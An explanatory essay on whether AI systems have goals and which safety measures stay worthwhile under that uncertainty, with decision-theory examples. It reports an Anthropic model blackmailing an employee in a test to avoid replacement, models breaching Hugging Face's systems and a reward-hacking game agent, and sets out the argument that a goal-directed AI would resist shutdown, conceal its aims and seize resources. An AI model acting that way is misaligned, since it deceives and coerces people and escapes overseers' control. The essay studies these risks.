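# AI safety measures that do not depend on whether AI systems have goals

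## What do people disagree about when they disagree about machine agency?

People who study how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm disagree about whether those systems have goals of their own. Most of the systems at issue today are large language models, which developers train to continue passages of text and then train further to answer questions, write software and operate other programs. On the *agentic picture*, advanced AI systems have, or will come to have, fairly stable goals that they pursue across situations, including against their developers' wishes. On the *non-agentic picture*, AI systems are tools or processes without goals of their own, so harm comes from users, designers, institutions and malfunction.

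Both pictures have well-known defenders. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) is sceptical of that remark. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and object to treating it as something like a separate species. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they compare the models to libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which also connect people who never meet.

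People in both camps nonetheless recommend much of the same safety work. Whether that makes sense depends on what exactly they disagree about, and the phrase "AI agent" is not much help here, because it covers three separate claims:

- The system acts for long stretches without a person approving each step. This is *autonomy*.
- A goal that the system pursues in varied circumstances best explains and predicts its behaviour. The degree to which this holds is its *goal-directedness*.
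- The system really has beliefs and desires, in the sense in which a person has them.

### Autonomy and goal-directedness

People who follow the field no longer seriously dispute that AI systems can work autonomously. The AI testing nonprofit METR tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, and in its original data that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that length here means the time a human expert needs for the task, not the time the model runs. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are still improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure.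 But a system's autonomy doesn't show whether it has goals, since even a dishwasher can run for two hours without supervision.

Goal-directedness is harder. The usual starting point is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which allows an observer to ascribe beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it will do. Someone playing against a chess program predicts its next move by asking which move would help it win, because tracing the electronics would take too long.

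MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. In their simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, equally likely to be the left or the right. The observer writes down a family of predictions, each made by assuming that the mouse is after the cheese and has a certain level of competence, and picks the one that best fits the mouse's behaviour. The score is the average log-probability that this prediction assigns to the mouse's actual moves, minus the log-probability that a coin toss would assign. A mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. One that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero.

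That measure mixes willingness with skill, since a clumsy mouse scores low however keen it is. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They defined goal-directedness as the propensity to use available capabilities for a given goal, and computed it as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{score with full use of its abilities} - \text{random score}}$$

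In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a noisy measuring tool. The researchers first tested how well each model could estimate a single block's height when that was its only task, then simulated how tall a tower a model with that skill should build. Most models fell short of that height, often because they took too few measurements. The result describes older models, from spring 2025 or earlier, but it is still useful to distinguish between having an ability and applying it.

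Everitt and colleagues measured how hard a model works at a "given goal", meaning one the experimenters had set. But the agentic picture needs something stronger, a goal that nobody assigned or that persists when people try to replace it. MacDermott and colleagues extend their measure to cases where the observer does not know the goal. They search a class of candidate goals for the one that best predicts the system's behavior, though the observer still has to choose the class.

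Some researchers doubt that there is a fact about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises the intentional stance as the view that the question has no observer-independent answer, and that we can only ask how well the description models the system's behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a model's internal states. Even so, the dispute is more than verbal, because the two sides make different predictions about what a system will do in the next situation. Someone who describes it as pursuing a goal expects it to find new means when the old ones fail, while someone who describes it as a tool does not.

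### How goals could lead to catastrophe

The agentic picture matters for safety mainly because of one argument. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, gave an early version of it in *The basic AI drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined it in 2012. In outline:

1. Developers build a system that can predict the consequences of actions, plan, and carry out its plans better than people can.
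2. The system has some goal that it pursues across situations. Its intelligence does not guarantee that the goal is a good one, because nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis.
3. Some things help with almost any goal: staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged, and having more resources. This is the thesis of instrumental convergence.
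4. The system therefore has reason to avoid shutdown, to stop people from altering its goal, and to acquire money, computers or energy, although nobody asked it to.
5. If people would object, it also has reason to conceal what it is doing until they can no longer interfere.
6. If it is capable enough, it succeeds, and people lose control permanently.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) retells the standard example, which comes from Bostrom, of a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine might kill people, without malice, to prevent them from switching it off or to use the atoms in their bodies for paperclips.

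None of these steps requires consciousness or felt desire. A person can believe that no machine has ever wanted anything and still accept the whole argument, provided that some machine behaves reliably enough as if it wanted something. The third of the three claims, about real beliefs and desires, may matter a lot for how people ought to treat AI systems, but it matters little in the debate about catastrophe, where the argument depends mostly on step 2.

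How single-mindedly the system pursues its goal also matters. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles depend on *partial* goal-directedness. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. A system that pursues goals only within such limits would stop somewhere before step 4. The argument therefore applies only to a system that is both capable and rather single-minded, and people who find it convincing usually think that competition and training for results push systems in that direction.

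An early response was to avoid building agents at all. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2012 that advanced AI could work as a "tool", like a mapping service that calculates the best route and leaves the driving to the user. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that advanced AI was more likely to arrive as many services with narrow tasks than as one agent with one overarching goal. Critics of tool AI answered that users would soon want the tool to act on its own recommendations. The critics were right about autonomy, but the debate left open whether a tool that works alone for long stretches thereby comes to have goals.

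### Harm without machine goals

Several routes to serious harm do not involve step 2. The most obvious is misuse, such as when a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network and the only goal is the criminal's. Kasirzadeh's list of such dangers includes automated cyberattacks, weaponised drones, large-scale propaganda and mass surveillance.

An AI system can also malfunction without having goals. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so during testing it was in effect using the doctor's diagnosis to make its prediction.

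A less familiar risk is the slow loss of human influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep close human oversight lose out to firms that do not, and income no longer goes mainly to workers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each of these changes also makes the others harder to resist. For example, companies that grow rich on AI can spend the money on shaping policy and public opinion. In the end people can no longer direct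 resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps cannot meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues write that all of this could happen "without any coordinated power-seeking", and that making each AI system faithful to its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

Kasirzadeh contrasts the *decisive* hypothesis, in which catastrophe comes as one abrupt event, with an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken institutions until a moderate shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kulveit and colleagues allow for a quieter outcome, in which growth continues and living standards hold up, but the economy has less and less to do with what people want.

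Both accounts have critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios of this type assume that technical progress in AI will continue without interruption. Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not think that AI systems have goals, expect organisations to adopt AI over decades, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which would leave institutions time to adapt. The dispute about the speed of adoption is therefore separate from the one about agency, and people on either side of the agency dispute can worry about gradual disempowerment or reject it. Gradual disempowerment does require AI systems to be autonomous and people to be willing to hand decisions over to them.

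### The "plot extender" argument

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) make one of the more ambitious recent cases for the non-agentic picture by claiming that the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself. A rogue AI is supposed to be general enough to cope with the real world, yet so literal-minded that it carries out a command to ruinous lengths. A chess engine is literal-minded, but it operates in a closed world where nothing calls its goal into question. In the open world, they argue, plans keep failing in unforeseen ways, and general intelligence consists partly in stepping back to ask whether the plan still makes sense. They conclude that a truly general system would be able to do this, and so would not turn the world into paperclips.

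Archer and Suhendra argue that language models are "plot extenders" that continue a storyline set up by the preceding text and never experience the storyline itself as absurd. In their view, adding a body or tools does not change this. An Anthropic model blackmailed an employee in a test to avoid being replaced, and OpenAI models breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Archer and Suhendra interpret both incidents as showing the limits of the models' generality rather than rebellion.

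Some evidence supports them. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, a task with no checkable answer, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. But the newest models rate "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, where models a year earlier were clearly below it, so an argument based on what models cannot do may not hold for long.

The agentic reply begins with the orthogonality thesis and does not depend on that trend. Archer and Suhendra assume that a mind able to reflect on its plan would come to see the plan as people do. But a system could understand that people find its goal absurd without having any reason to care. Many intelligent people have thought hard about terrible plans and gone ahead with them. If a system can do the same, the feared machine need not be obtuse, and the contradiction disappears.

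The more practical part of the reply is that if a model with access to an email account continues a story about an AI resisting replacement, it sends a real email. It makes little difference to the recipient whether the model is an agent or is only continuing a story about one very well.

A plot extender may contain something that works like a plan. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model steer through a grid of walls to a target square. Its performance held steady when they rotated or mirrored the grid, and when a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key in every run. They could decode a rough map of its position and the target from its internal activity, along with several of its planned moves. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked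 up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. Archer and Suhendra could fairly cite that result as support for their view, since in stories and games a key is there to be picked up.

The experiment doesn't settle whether models have goals of their own, because the researchers chose the target. If models only extend the plot they are given, a different context should produce a different "goal", and bad behaviour should mostly disappear along with the setting that prompted it. If models are agents, some aims should persist across settings. Arghal and colleagues say that no established method exists for attributing goals to such systems, so for now people have to choose safety measures without knowing which view is right.

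### Six measures

Six measures come up again and again in the recommendations of both camps:

- Capability evaluations test what a model can do, such as finding security flaws in software or helping to make a weapon.
- Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings.
- Compute governance is policy that acts on AI through chips, data centres and the amount of computation that developers use.
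- Security for model weights protects the learned numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who holds them can run it.
- Halting capability is the technical, organisational and legal ability to stop a model's training, use or spread quickly.
- Incident reporting collects accounts of harm and near misses so that developers and governments can learn from them.

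## What makes a safety measure robust to this uncertainty?

People who think that some of these measures make sense whether or not AI systems have goals tend to call them *robust*. The word has several meanings, and a measure can be robust in one sense but not in another.

Policy analysts use the word "robust" mostly for decisions under *deep uncertainty*. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the research institute RAND, defines this as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, which model describes the forces at work, how probable the possibilities are, or how to value the outcomes. The dispute about machine agency fits this definition because the two sides have different models of what an AI system is and would give very different odds on which model is right.

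### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A funder has one unit of effort to spend on one of three measures. The first is a system for reporting AI incidents. The second is research into what goals a model has and how to change them. The third is open release, which means publishing the weights of a powerful model so that defenders, such as a hospital's security team, can use it freely. Doing nothing is worth zero.

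| Measure | Value if AI is goal-directed | Value if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 3 | 3 |
| Research on model goals | 10 | 0 |
| Open release for defenders | −8 | 6 |

Reporting helps equally whether or not AI models have goals. Research on goals is very valuable if models have them and useless otherwise. Open release helps defenders, but if the model turns out to pursue aims of its own, nobody can recall the copies. Real systems could be goal-directed to some degree, so dividing them into two cases is a simplification.

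### Better than the alternatives, or better than nothing

The strongest kind of robustness is *dominance*, where a measure does better than every alternative under both pictures. If one of the three measures were dominant, the funder could ignore the dispute about agency. None of them is, because research on goals does best in the first column and open release does best in the second. Dominance is probably rare in practice too, because only by coincidence would the best response to a machine with its own aims also be the best response to careless companies and malicious users.

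A *no-regret measure* only has to do at least as well as doing nothing, whether or not AI systems have goals. Reporting passes this test comfortably, and open release fails it. Research on goals just barely passes, since the worst it can do is achieve nothing. The term "no-regret" is a bit misleading, because a funder who chose reporting could regret it a great deal if they learned that research on goals would have done three times as much good. The test also leaves out the effort and money a measure takes, even though money that achieves nothing is a loss if it could have paid for something useful.

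Reporting is also *agency-neutral*, since its benefit is the same under both pictures. Research on goals is a no-regret measure but is not agency-neutral. An agency-neutral measure can have little benefit or even do harm. For example, a measure worth 1 in both columns is neutral, and so is a measure worth −2 in both.

A measure that helps under both pictures is therefore better than doing nothing, but it may not be better than everything else the next dollar could buy. A funder who thinks the two pictures are equally likely can agree that reporting helps either way and still have good reason to spend the dollar on research into goals, which is worth 5 on average, compared with 3 for reporting. Someone who is 90% sure of the non-agentic picture can also agree that reporting helps either way but prefer open release, which is then worth 4.6.

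### The worst case and the worst regret

Those averages need a probability. The statistician Abraham Wald worked on rules for deciding without one. His main proposal is in the title of his 1945 paper, *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011), a history of these ideas, explains that Wald treated such a decision as a game against Nature. Nature does not intend harm, but because the player does not know what Nature has chosen, Wald thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if Nature were trying to do the most damage.

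When the numbers are gains rather than losses, the rule is called *maximin*, which means choosing the measure with the best worst case. The worst cases are 3 for reporting, 0 for research on goals and −8 for open release, so a funder who follows maximin chooses reporting.

Maximin ignores everything except the worst case. The funder would still have to choose reporting even if research on goals were worth ten million in the first column. The statistician Leonard Savage discussed this problem in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), a review of Wald's work. According to Giocoli, Savage considered the rule "ultra-pessimistic" when applied to plain losses, and pointed out that in some cases no amount of evidence would change what its followers do.

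Savage applied the rule instead to what decision theorists now call *regret*, the gap between what a choice achieves and what the best available choice would have achieved in the same circumstances. For measure *j* in situation *f*,

$$\text{regret}(j,f) = \max_{j'} \text{value}(j',f) - \text{value}(j,f)$$

If AI is goal-directed, the best choice is worth 10, so a funder who picked reporting has a regret of 7. If AI is not goal-directed, the best choice is worth 6. *Relative regret*, in the last column below, is each regret divided by the value of the best choice in the same case.

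| Measure | Regret if AI is goal-directed | Regret if it is not | Worst regret | Worst relative regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 7 | 3 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Research on model goals | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Open release for defenders | 18 | 0 | 18 | 1.8 |

A funder who follows *minimax regret*, the rule of making the largest possible regret as small as possible, chooses research on goals. Maximin leads to a different choice, though both are cautious rules for deciding without probabilities. They differ because maximin limits how bad the result can be, while minimax regret limits how much better another choice could have turned out.

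Even the choice between plain and relative regret matters. Lempert and colleagues explain the appeal of relative regret by noting that falling $100 short of the best strategy hurts more when that strategy earns $200 than when it earns $1,000,000. Under relative regret, reporting comes out ahead again.

Another odd feature of minimax regret is that adding a proposal nobody intends to carry out can change which measure a funder should choose. Suppose a lobbyist proposes a fourth measure, publishing every new model on the day it is finished, worth −20 if AI is goal-directed and 8 if it is not. No cautious funder would adopt it, but the best possible result in the second column is now 8, which raises the worst regret of research on goals from 6 to 8. The worst regret of reporting is still 7, so the funder should switch to reporting.

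Lempert and colleagues cite several more faults that Savage himself listed, including that an unlikely catastrophe can determine the whole decision. They therefore look for a looser standard than the smallest worst regret. They call a strategy robust if it never does much worse than the other options across many possible futures, judged by any of the parties' values. Analysts use a computer to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios and search them for cases where a strategy fails badly. If the search finds none, the case for the strategy is stronger.

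Lempert and colleagues' approach also suggests that the two-column table covers too few scenarios. They warn that considering too narrow a set is a worse mistake than including a few impossible scenarios. The table compares only two pictures of machine agency, but futures also differ in how capable AI becomes, how quickly organisations adopt it and who controls it. A measure worth 3 in both columns may be worth much less in some combination of these that nobody has examined.

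### Dividing the effort

Funders rarely have to put everything into one measure. Suppose the funder can divide the effort, and each measure's benefit is proportional to its share. If a fraction *x* goes to reporting and the rest to research on goals, the regret is 7*x* if AI is goal-directed and 6 − 3*x* if it is not. The two are equal at *x* = 0.6, so with 60% on reporting and 40% on research, the worst regret is 4.2, which is lower than for any single measure. No other division does better, but three quarters on research and one quarter on open release, with no reporting, comes close at 4.5.

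This mix is a *hedge*, and the economist Charles Manski has defended hedges of this type in public policy. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, imagines a disease called x-pox that kills everyone who goes untreated. There are two treatments, but only one works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment saves either the whole population or nobody. If it gives each treatment to half the population, exactly half will survive. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy, so he doesn't claim that rationality requires hedging.

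He also observes that a community can hedge by giving different patients different treatments, although an individual patient, who takes one treatment and lives or dies, cannot. Similarly, an AI safety researcher need not spend 60% of their career on incident reports, and a small charity may do better by specialising, as long as the field as a whole covers both possibilities.

The case for hedging is stronger when decisions repeat. *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (Manski, 2025) discusses *adaptive diversification*, which is possible when a planner treats one group after another, because the results from one group can guide the treatment of the next. A funder who backs both reporting and research on goals could likewise learn something about which is worth more.

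How well a hedge works depends on whether returns are proportional to spending. If the first grants in each area pay for the most valuable work, the case for spreading money is stronger than the example suggests. But if a reporting system is useless until most companies take part, 60% of the necessary effort may achieve almost nothing. Some measures also can't be divided, so publishing a quarter of a model, for example, can't be expected to provide a quarter of the benefit.

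### Expected value and the dispute over probabilities

Let *p* be the probability that AI is goal-directed. The *expected value* of each measure is the average of its two values, weighted by their probabilities:

- Incident reporting: 3
- Research on model goals: 10*p*
- Open release: −8*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − 14*p*

Reporting is the best single choice only if *p* is between 3/14 (about 0.21) and 0.30. Open release is better than reporting below that range, and research on goals is better above it. Lempert and colleagues advise anyone who uses probabilities to ask how different those probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. Reporting is better than nothing for every value of *p*, but it is no longer the best choice if *p* turns out to be 0.35 instead of 0.25.

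The best choice depends on the payoffs as well as the probability. If reporting were worth 5 instead of 3, it would be the best choice for any *p* between about 0.07 and 0.50, and it would also have the smallest maximum regret.

But where would *p* come from? Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can supply numbers of this kind. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they discuss estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and consider three ways of justifying one:

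- **From past cases.** Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For extinction caused by AI there are no similar cases.
- **From a theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of technical progress and government.
- **From personal judgment.** Here they speak of "feelings dressed up as numbers".

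They cite as evidence a forecasting tournament from late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. Estimates from AI experts at the high end and forecasters at the low end differed by a factor of at least 100.

Track records would not help much either, because they hardly show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a number below 1%. With a standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident of seeing that the other forecaster is better.

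They also argue that a liberal democracy needs to justify restrictions on its citizens with reasons that don't depend on beliefs many sensible people dispute. They recommend policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". A reader objected in the comments that the risk could also be high, and asked whether policies shouldn't be helpful in that case too. In the invented example, a funder who looked only at the second column would approve open release and never notice the −8. The definition in their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute avoids this problem. It says robust policies remain helpful, or at least not harmful, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong, whatever those assumptions are.

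Their objection also applies to the probability that AI systems have goals, though perhaps with less force, because researchers can run experiments on existing AI systems but not on extinction.

The main reply to them is that a funder gives weight to each picture anyway by spending money. Anyone who puts the whole budget into reporting, even someone who refuses to name a probability, acts like a person who believes that *p* is between 0.21 and 0.30. The 60/40 split came from a rule that doesn't use *p*, but a person who cared only about expected value would be content with it only if *p* were exactly 0.30, where reporting and research on goals are both worth 3.

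That is an instance of a general result. As Giocoli explains, Wald showed that under fairly general conditions the choice with the best worst case is also the best choice on average for some set of probabilities. Savage went further in a 1954 book, proving that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency rules chooses as if maximising expected value with some definite set of probabilities. Lempert and colleagues, who distrust single forecasts, make the related point that people who select a strategy have implicitly treated the futures in which it does badly as unimportant.

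The reply is correct, but a weight inferred from a decision does not justify that decision. The figure of 0.30 comes entirely from the invented payoffs, not from evidence about AI. If reporting had been worth 4, the same reasoning would have given 0.40. A government that wants to forbid something owes people a justification, so Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the arithmetic and still object to restrictions that rest on made-up probabilities.

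A foundation dividing its grants, by contrast, isn't restricting anyone, and it has to decide whether the agentic picture deserves a tenth of its attention or half. It would do better to state a rough range and let others criticise it than to leave the weights unexamined. Decision rules that don't use probabilities, such as maximin and minimax regret, would still require it to guess the payoffs. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the consequences of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as in size.

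### Keeping options open

A measure can also be robust because it lets people change course later. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced this idea to environmental policy in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model in its simplest form. A planner can develop a piece of land now or preserve it for the time being. Development is permanent. At the start of the second period the planner learns how much developed and preserved land are really worth, and can then still develop land that is intact. If *D* and *W* are the second-period values of developed land and wilderness, and E stands for the average over what the planner might learn, then the value of keeping the option open is

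$$\text{option value} = \mathrm{E}[\max(D, W)] - \max(\mathrm{E}[D], \mathrm{E}[W])$$

The first term describes a planner who chooses after learning the truth, and the second describes one who chooses beforehand using averages. The difference is never negative, because a planner who learns more can always make the same choice they would have made without the information. Fisher stresses that the result does not require the planner to dislike risk.

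Open release is irreversible in the same way as development. Suppose that the values in the example apply in each of two periods, that a funder who chooses release now is committed to it in both, and that researchers find out in between whether AI is goal-directed. Let *p* be 0.1, at which release is clearly better in a single period. Releasing now is worth 4.6 in each period, or 9.2 in total. Choosing reporting now is worth 3 in the first period. In the second, the funder picks research on goals if AI is goal-directed and open release if it is not, which is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 on average. The total is 9.4, so waiting is slightly better. If the funder expected to learn nothing, waiting would be worth only 3 + 4.6 = 7.6. The option value is therefore 9.4 − 7.6 = 1.8. The prospect of learning lowers the value of *p* above which reporting beats release from 0.21 to about 0.09.

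The OECD lists three conditions for an option value of this kind: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The third is doubtful here, since researchers have no established method for finding out whether a system has goals of its own. People can also disagree about which choice is irreversible. Someone who holds the agentic picture may say that it will be too late to start studying models' goals once the models are very capable. If so, keeping options open means funding that research now.

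A plan can specify in advance how it will change course. Lempert and colleagues give the example of a firm that launches a product in a test market and expands only if it sells. They find that robust strategies are often *adaptive* in this sense. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha 2026) applies the idea to AI. People who cannot agree on how likely a disaster is can still tell each other what they would do if they saw signs of one. Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a library of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating the threshold at which they would act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside.

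Mengesha supports the proposal with experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to contribute to a common fund to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When they did not know where the threshold was, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. He attributes the collapse to each player's doubts about what the others would do. Published plans could reduce those doubts, though they would not show where the threshold is.

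### Acting on a shared cause

So far the 3 in both columns for reporting has been an unsupported assumption. One good reason to expect equal numbers is that the two routes to harm share a step. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences against ordinary bioterrorism, such as limits on access to dangerous materials and equipment, will also work against terrorists who use AI. The argument extends to the agentic picture, because an AI system that set out to make a pathogen would also need someone to supply the materials.

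This is in some ways a better basis for robustness than a table of payoffs, because people can check whether the two routes meet. But a barrier on a shared route may not stop everyone equally well. A supplier's identity check may deter most criminals but fail against a system that is very good at forging documents. A barrier also does not prevent harms that take another route, such as gradual disempowerment, which does not require anyone to order a pathogen.

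### Support from both sides

Finally, people may call a measure robust when both camps support it. In the example, someone certain of the agentic picture would rank research on goals first, reporting second and open release last, and someone certain of the non-agentic picture would rank them in the reverse order. They could easily agree on reporting, although each would rather spend the money on their first choice.

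Support is a kind of robustness that depends on what people think of a measure, whereas the other kinds depend on the measure's consequences. Both camps might overrate reporting, for example, because it takes little effort and offends nobody. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor want policies to be robust to mistaken assumptions and, separately, acceptable to people with a wide range of values.

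Savage links them, however. He thought a single person always has some opinion about the odds and so doesn't need minimax regret, but a group whose members disagree may well need it. For such a group the rule is a compromise, and Giocoli quotes Savage's description of its aim: "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion shall be as small as possible". The 60/40 split fits this description, because each camp, judging by its own picture, believes the funder has given up 4.2.

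Equal sacrifices don't leave both camps equally well off. Each by its own valuation, the agentic camp gets 5.8 out of a possible 10, while the non-agentic camp gets 1.8 out of a possible 6, with nothing for open release. The split would also be the same if one camp had ten members and the other ten thousand. Lempert and colleagues call this undemocratic and add that participants can manipulate the result by lying. If the agentic camp claimed that research on goals was worth 12 when it believed the value was 10, the share of money for that research would rise from 40% to 50%.

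## What have people with opposing pictures agreed to do?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a tool, have listed many measures that they think both camps could accept. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they warn that ordinary compromise is unlikely to work, because a policy that helps contain a superintelligent machine may also concentrate power in a few companies. But some measures require no compromise, such as transparency, which they call "unconditionally helpful" for reducing risk.

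The list is part of their case for *resilience*, a society's capacity to absorb and limit harm wherever it comes from. They sort resilience policies into four classes and consider three of them no-regret:

- Policies that strengthen society in general, such as protecting the free press and fair labour markets.
- Policies that make later defences possible. Examples are research on AI risks, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, technical experts in government, international cooperation and public education about AI.
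- Policies that address AI risks directly and would help whatever AI turns out to be. These include early warning systems, defences against known risks, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, mandatory reporting of adverse events, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.

The remaining class includes the open release of powerful models, which they think would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

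Some items on the no-regret list are less likely to be regretted than others. A free press seems unlikely to help a rogue machine. But someone who holds the agentic picture could object to incentives for defenders to adopt AI, since a power company that uses a model to protect its network also gives the model access to that network. Other items are so general that people could endorse them and still want opposite things. For example, people who endorse cooperation between governments might want it used to restrict AI or to spread it.

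Narayanan and Kapoor recommend compromise on research funding. They want more money for questions that are important under their own view, such as how criminals use AI. They also suggest *adversarial collaborations*, in which researchers with opposing views work on a question together.

### A joint statement

A few months later, Narayanan and Kapoor did something similar. Their best-known opponents are Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, who published the scenario *AI 2027* in the same month as the essay. The AI 2027 team thinks AI will probably automate AI research within a decade and then improve very quickly.

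In July 2025, people from both sides attended a workshop hosted by CSET, a research centre on technology policy at Georgetown University. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised when they failed to find any. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, drafted a text about what they had in common, and the others revised it until they felt it represented their views. It appeared in November 2025 as Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Its main policy points are:

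- Nobody has solved *alignment*, the problem of training AI systems to behave as people want. Research on it deserves investment, including research on interpretability. Meanwhile people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is.
- Current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
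- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test models during and after training. Whistleblowers and outside researchers should have more protection.
- Governments need enough technical expertise to follow what AI companies are doing.
- Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

They also agree that AI spreading through the economy is generally good. But they don't mention compute governance, security for model weights or the ability to halt a model, so the statement is evidence of agreement on only about half of the six measures that both camps often recommend.

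The two sides agree about what would follow if the other's forecast came true, but not about which forecast is right. The AI 2027 team accepts that AI will be a normal technology until something close to "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI arrived within ten years, the world would not be normal at all. Kokotajlo and two colleagues gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

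Part of the shared forecast was that, before strong AGI, AI would mostly work as a tool and would not operate autonomously for long periods. That part has quickly become dated, because METR's measurements show that the tasks models can complete without help have kept getting longer since the forecast was made.

Both groups also describe where they still disagree on policy. Narayanan and Kapoor think other ways of controlling AI will help even if alignment remains unsolved. The AI 2027 team agrees for weaker systems but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it considers alignment extremely important. It also thinks people might hand important decisions to AI once someone has rigorously shown that the systems are aligned or under adequate control.

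People who agree on a measure may still mean different things by "misaligned." In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use the word for a system that acts against its developer's or user's intent because someone specified the objective badly. One of their examples is a program for a boat-racing game that circled endlessly, hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. The AI 2027 team worries about systems that people can no longer control. Both can agree to treat every system as possibly misaligned, even though they have very different systems in mind.

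These two camps match the agentic and non-agentic pictures only roughly. In a guide to their position, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology before the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor say their safety argument rests mainly on control. They think people can control AI without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Their economic argument rests on slow adoption, and they note that a reader can accept either argument without the other. Someone who believes that AI systems have goals could still side with them, expecting ordinary security to contain those systems. It is also possible to see AI systems as only tools and expect them to transform the economy by 2030.

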